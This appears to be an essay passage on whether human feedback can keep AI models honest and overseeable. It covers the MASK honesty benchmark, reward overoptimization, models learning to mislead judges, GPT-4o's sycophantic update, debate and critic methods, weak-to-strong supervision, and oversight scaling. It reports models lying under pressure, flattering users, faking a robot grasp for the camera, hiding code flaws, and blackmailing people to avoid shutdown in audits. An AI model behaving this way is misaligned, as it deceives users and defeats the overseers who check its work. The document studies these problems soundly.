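*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Scale and the Center for AI Safety, tests honesty. Earlier tests mostly counted correct answers, so a model could seem more honest by knowing more. MASK compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when it has no reason to lie.

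Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A person writes a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The testers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. Another model identifies the position each answer takes, and a program compares the positions. A model that gives 11.4% when asked neutrally but 8% in the press statement has lied, while one that gives 8% both times is honest but wrong. Evasive answers and answers from a model with no consistent belief do not count as lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark, lists the six kinds of pressure in its prompts, including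 requests to invent statistics and to stand by an earlier falsehood.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. No model in the main comparison was openly honest more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match in order) but scored lower on honesty (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the lower honesty, because larger models hold consistent beliefs more often and the test can only count a lie when a model has a consistent belief. Still, the study found no sign that more capable models were more honest. The models date from early 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates do not describe current systems.

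The automated scoring agreed with human scoring in 86.4% of sampled cases. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied, its answers matched the benchmark's scoring 83.6% of the time.

If alignment only means fitting outputs to preferences, writing a misleading press statement at a user's request could count as success. Labelers can help prevent this if a developer tells them to mark down falsehoods, even those a user wants. The large differences between models suggest that such choices matter, and Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores more to design and fine-tuning than to general capability. A simple instruction to be honest raised the scores of two older Llama 2 models by about 12% and 9%, but did not stop them from lying.

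MASK also shows that Scale could run stricter checks than those behind Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers tried generating the pressure prompts automatically, but the results were poor and repetitive, so they had people write them instead. Contributors had to pass a quiz and could submit only three tasks at first. Separate auditors later sampled 10% of the finished work to make sure the error rate was below 5%. The same routine would cost more for Humanity's Last Exam, because research-level chemistry is much harder to check than facts like a poverty rate.

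### Scale's commercial interest

Demand for human feedback (RLHF) helped raise Scale's annualised revenue from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023, according to Forbes, as quoted by Interconnects. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that it reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. *Scale AI* (Sawhney, Maini and Schultz, 2025) reports that Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, which implies a total value of about $29 billion. Wang moved to Meta as part of the deal.

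The deal made customers wary, because a data supplier sees unreleased models and learns what their developers are working on. Sacra reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. Fortune reports, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI had already been relying more on rivals such as Mercor, which specialises in finding experts. The departures after June 2025 are weak evidence that Scale's data was bad, since a customer could be happy with the data and still not want Meta to learn its plans.

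Wang had a commercial incentive to call expert data indispensable whether or not it was, so his word alone should not persuade anyone. That incentive is not evidence against the claim either, since he would have it even if he were right. He may have started a data company because he already believed that data was the bottleneck, as his story about the fridge suggests. Evidence from people who do not sell labels, such as DeepSeek's researchers, would be more useful.

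Scale AI reports that a few examples are enough to fix a model's style and formatting, while errors in reasoning keep falling as the number of examples grows. Scale sells examples and benefits from that finding, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. Customers' spending is also evidence that the data improves models, because developers can measure whether a dataset helps and stop buying if it does not. But this is better evidence of usefulness than of honesty. A developer may keep buying data that improves a model's code even if it doesn't make the model more honest.

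## What happens when people cannot judge the answers

Jan Leike helped to develop RLHF and led alignment research at OpenAI in 2023, but he did not expect the method to keep working as models improved. RLHF rewards answers that a judge approves, so it depends on the judge being able to tell good work from bad. "Humans don't scale with AI progress", he said that year in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Once a model's work is too difficult for its judges to check, they can approve bad answers, and RLHF then rewards the model for producing them.

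Leike gave the example of a model that writes code. If reviewers mark it down for every bug they find, the model could learn to avoid bugs in general or only those that reviewers find. The feedback also shows which bugs reviewers miss, which a malicious model could use to hide a security hole.

Paul Christiano, a principal architect of RLHF whom Wang met at a summer camp around 2014, had a broader version of this worry. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that machine learning would widen the gap between goals people can measure, such as persuading someone, and goals they care about, such as helping that person find out what is true. A small example had already appeared in the 2017 experiments he and Leike worked on, where a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the judges as if it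 had grasped it. A second camera would have revealed the problem, but it is hard to say what equivalent check would work for a research plan.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separates problems that better practice could fix from fundamental ones that need something other than RLHF. It counts careless, biased and malicious labelers as fixable. The fundamental problems it lists include people's inability to evaluate difficult work well and the ease with which a model can mislead them. Most of Scale's quality control deals with the fixable problems.

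### When approval and quality separate

RLHF can go wrong in two ways. The reward model can wrongly predict what people would approve, and people can approve bad work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the first error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller models to predict which answers it would score higher. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

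One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scored highest. The true score then followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors catch up. The peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, quality peaks at d = 2 and is back where it started at d = 4. Since d² = log n − (n − 1)/n for this method, the peak comes at about 150 answers and the gain disappears at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of the same general shape, with log d in place of d inside the bracket.

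Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, so more data of the kind Scale sells does help with this problem. The models are long obsolete, but the failure still mattered in 2025, when DeepSeek kept its preference training short for the same reason. However, even a perfect reward model would only predict the judge's approval. Gao and colleagues could not test whether the judge was right, because they had defined the judge's score as the truth.

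In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers were about a long passage that the judges had little time to read, and others were programs for coding problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing, although the researchers had not asked for this. On the reading task, it had become better at selecting or inventing evidence for a wrong answer. On the programming task, it wrote faulty code that was harder to read and that passed the few tests a judge was likely to try.

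These were small models from 2024, and judges with a whole afternoon would have caught more of the errors, so the problem is partly fixable. But a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of judgements can't spend an afternoon on each, and harder work takes longer to check properly.

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the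 model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. People can recognise flattery, so this case is little evidence about superhuman work. But it shows that training on answers people approve individually can produce a model they don't want, and that experts can notice problems that user ratings don't reveal.

### Helping the judge

Leike still saw a use for human judgement. His main reason for optimism was that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Mathematics gives an extreme case. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved for 167 years before November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof made with the company's model Claude.

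Other work has no such checker, and whether it is easier to judge than to produce depends on what the judge has to confirm. It is easy to confirm a bug in line 40 of a program once someone has pointed to it, but confirming that 10,000 lines contain no serious bug may be harder than writing them. Leike therefore wanted models to point out problems, so that a person would only have to check each one. Researchers call methods of this kind scalable oversight.

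*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, and the researchers trained the model on these examples. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with it did so less often than the model alone.

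A critic model can also fail to report a flaw that it can detect. Leike described to 80,000 Hours a way to measure this. Researchers train one copy of a model to classify code as buggy or clean, and prompt another copy to describe every bug it can find. If the classifier flags a program and the critic reports no bugs, the model has probably detected a flaw that the critique leaves out. The gap between what the classifier flags and what the critic reports shows how much assisted judges are missing, at least for flaws the model can detect.

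*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models defend opposite answers while a person judges who won, which rewards each model for exposing the other's errors. For example, if one model recommends visiting the Uffizi on a Monday, the judge may not know that the museum is closed that day, but the other model can win by quoting the opening hours. In a longer argument, the opponent only has to find one false step, and the judge only has to assess that step. Under ideal play, a judge who could otherwise check only short proofs can therefore settle a far larger class of problems (in complexity theory, PSPACE instead of NP). This result assumes that the honest side can always find the flaw and make the judge see it.

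Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters could read the story in question, but the judge could see verified quotations from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. But the debaters had more information than the judge, not more ability, and verified quotations make up for missing information very well. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the judge lacked a text, but on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge lacked skill, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

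Written principles let a few people state what they want once instead of paying for thousands of separate judgements. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers using a short list of principles, and then had a model choose the better answer from each pair. These choices replaced human labels about harmful content, but people still labelled helpfulness. Principles do not, however, help anyone find out whether a model has applied "be honest" correctly to a claim that no person can check.

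### Strong models with weak supervisors

Another possibility is that a strong model will learn the right lesson from a judge who makes mistakes. A model that already knows what a bug is might take imperfect feedback as a request for correct code, and ignore the reviewer's blind spots. Leike wanted experiments on this, and Burns and colleagues, in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), replaced the human supervisor with a much weaker model. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and measured the performance gap recovered:

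PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered close to 80% of the gap when the researchers added a training term that let it disagree confidently with the labels, a strong result given how much weaker its supervisor was. But when the task was training a reward model for ChatGPT, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The method did worst on this task, which matters most for human feedback because RLHF depends on the reward model. Burns and colleagues also acknowledged a flaw in the analogy with people. A model trained on most of what people have written may imitate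 human errors more easily than it imitates a small model's errors.

Leike did not plan to make people supervise a superintelligence directly. People would align a model about as good at alignment research as they are, and that model would help to align its successor, and so on. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, estimated how well such a chain would hold. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and fitted curves relating success to general ability, which they measured in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where a chess player would expect to score about 91% against the weaker side, they estimated these success rates for oversight in steps:

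| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden liar) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further as the gap grew. The games are simple and the models date from early 2025, so the rates are poor forecasts for any real laboratory. The differences between games may be more informative because they suggest that the choice of oversight method matters a great deal, though even the best method failed about half the time.

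By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more hopeful than he had ever been. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) relies mainly on automated audits. In these, one model puts another in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming someone, and a third model judges what it does. Claude models released in September and November 2025 behaved much better in these audits than those released in May, and OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too. A modest amount of targeted training data had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, in which agents blackmail or otherwise harm people to protect their goals. This is some of the best evidence that the right data can make a model better behaved as well as more capable, though it comes from the company that trained the models, and much of the data was synthetic.

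Leike credits part of this success to working "on easy mode", while people can still read and understand what models produce. *Alignment is not solved* compares the work beyond that point to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks without a clear right answer, and made little progress. They did not know why, but their best guess was that the tasks they had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, so a method built on reasoning had nothing to improve. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concludes that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

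Leike still thinks the chain can work, because people would be checking a human-level researcher in a field they know. A reader replied under the essay that science catches errors because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research and checking, they may all miss the same errors. The reader also pointed out that research involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot and which result looks worth pursuing, so a person could not simply pick out the doubtful parts and check those. Leike's proposal to have models replicate important results many times would catch random errors, but not errors that every copy makes.

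### What better experts can and cannot do

Wang would replace a weak judge with a better one, and expert judges clearly help. A doctor will reject a dangerous dose that a general labeler would accept. But judges have to improve quickly as the tasks get harder, even if difficult errors are no harder to spot than simple ones.

Suppose a judge approves every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. If 300 of a model's 1,000 answers are correct, the judge approves those and 70 wrong ones, so 19% of the approved answers are wrong. If the task is harder and only 10 of the 1,000 are correct, the same judge approves 99 wrong answers, and 91% of the answers rewarded in training are wrong. An expert who misses only 1% of errors would lower that share to about half. To bring it back to 19%, a judge could miss only about one wrong answer in 420.

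Wang's plan for experts and models to produce data together comes closer to scalable oversight. In his example, the expert criticises the model's draft, while in OpenAI's experiment the model criticised code and a person weighed the criticism. Both save expert time, and the lower rate of false complaints in OpenAI's experiment supports Wang's claim that a person and a model together can do better than the model alone. But both need a person who can recognise a valid criticism. Wang also favoured marking each step of a solution. This lowers the skill needed, but an expert must still understand the steps. Neither Wang's interviews nor Scale's published results include a test in which the model's work was beyond the best expert available.

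### Wang's warning of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Wang published an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that improve their own successors without limits (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than them in every field. He wrote that research in nearly every field could move at a pace "beyond what humans can understand or monitor".

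That is close to the condition under which Leike had said RLHF would fail. In the remarks that news reports quoted or paraphrased, Wang did not make this connection or mention human feedback. The closest remark is in Prokerala's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026), which reports him saying that the hardest problems in other fields are easier than the Riemann hypothesis but bring challenges of their own, such as "experimentation, data, and feedback loops". He was discussing obstacles to capability, and by "feedback loops" he most likely meant learning from results in the world.

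The essay is therefore weak evidence that Wang has changed his mind about human data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, reports that he listed "domain-specific know-how" among the remaining obstacles, and know-how is much of what he used to sell as frontier data. His forecast for models has changed more clearly. In 2024 he expected abilities to transfer very little between fields and said that human expertise would always add something. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports that he now considers the scientific problems of making models more capable probably solved, and expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in almost every field. Human expertise could still add something under that forecast, but it would contribute less than AI.

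Wang also criticised what he called lazy thinking in the industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) left out the start of his sentence, which made the belief appear to be his own. He wanted companies to go beyond work on safety, alignment and security and take "meaningfully different actions" from their default path.

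Giella reports that Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, responded by calling on elected officials to stop laboratories from handing control of humanity to superintelligent machines. Wang replied, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." Lichtenberg reports that Wang pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months, and to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers instead of to self-improving AI. Both measures could leave more time to find a way to judge work that people do not understand, but neither provides one.
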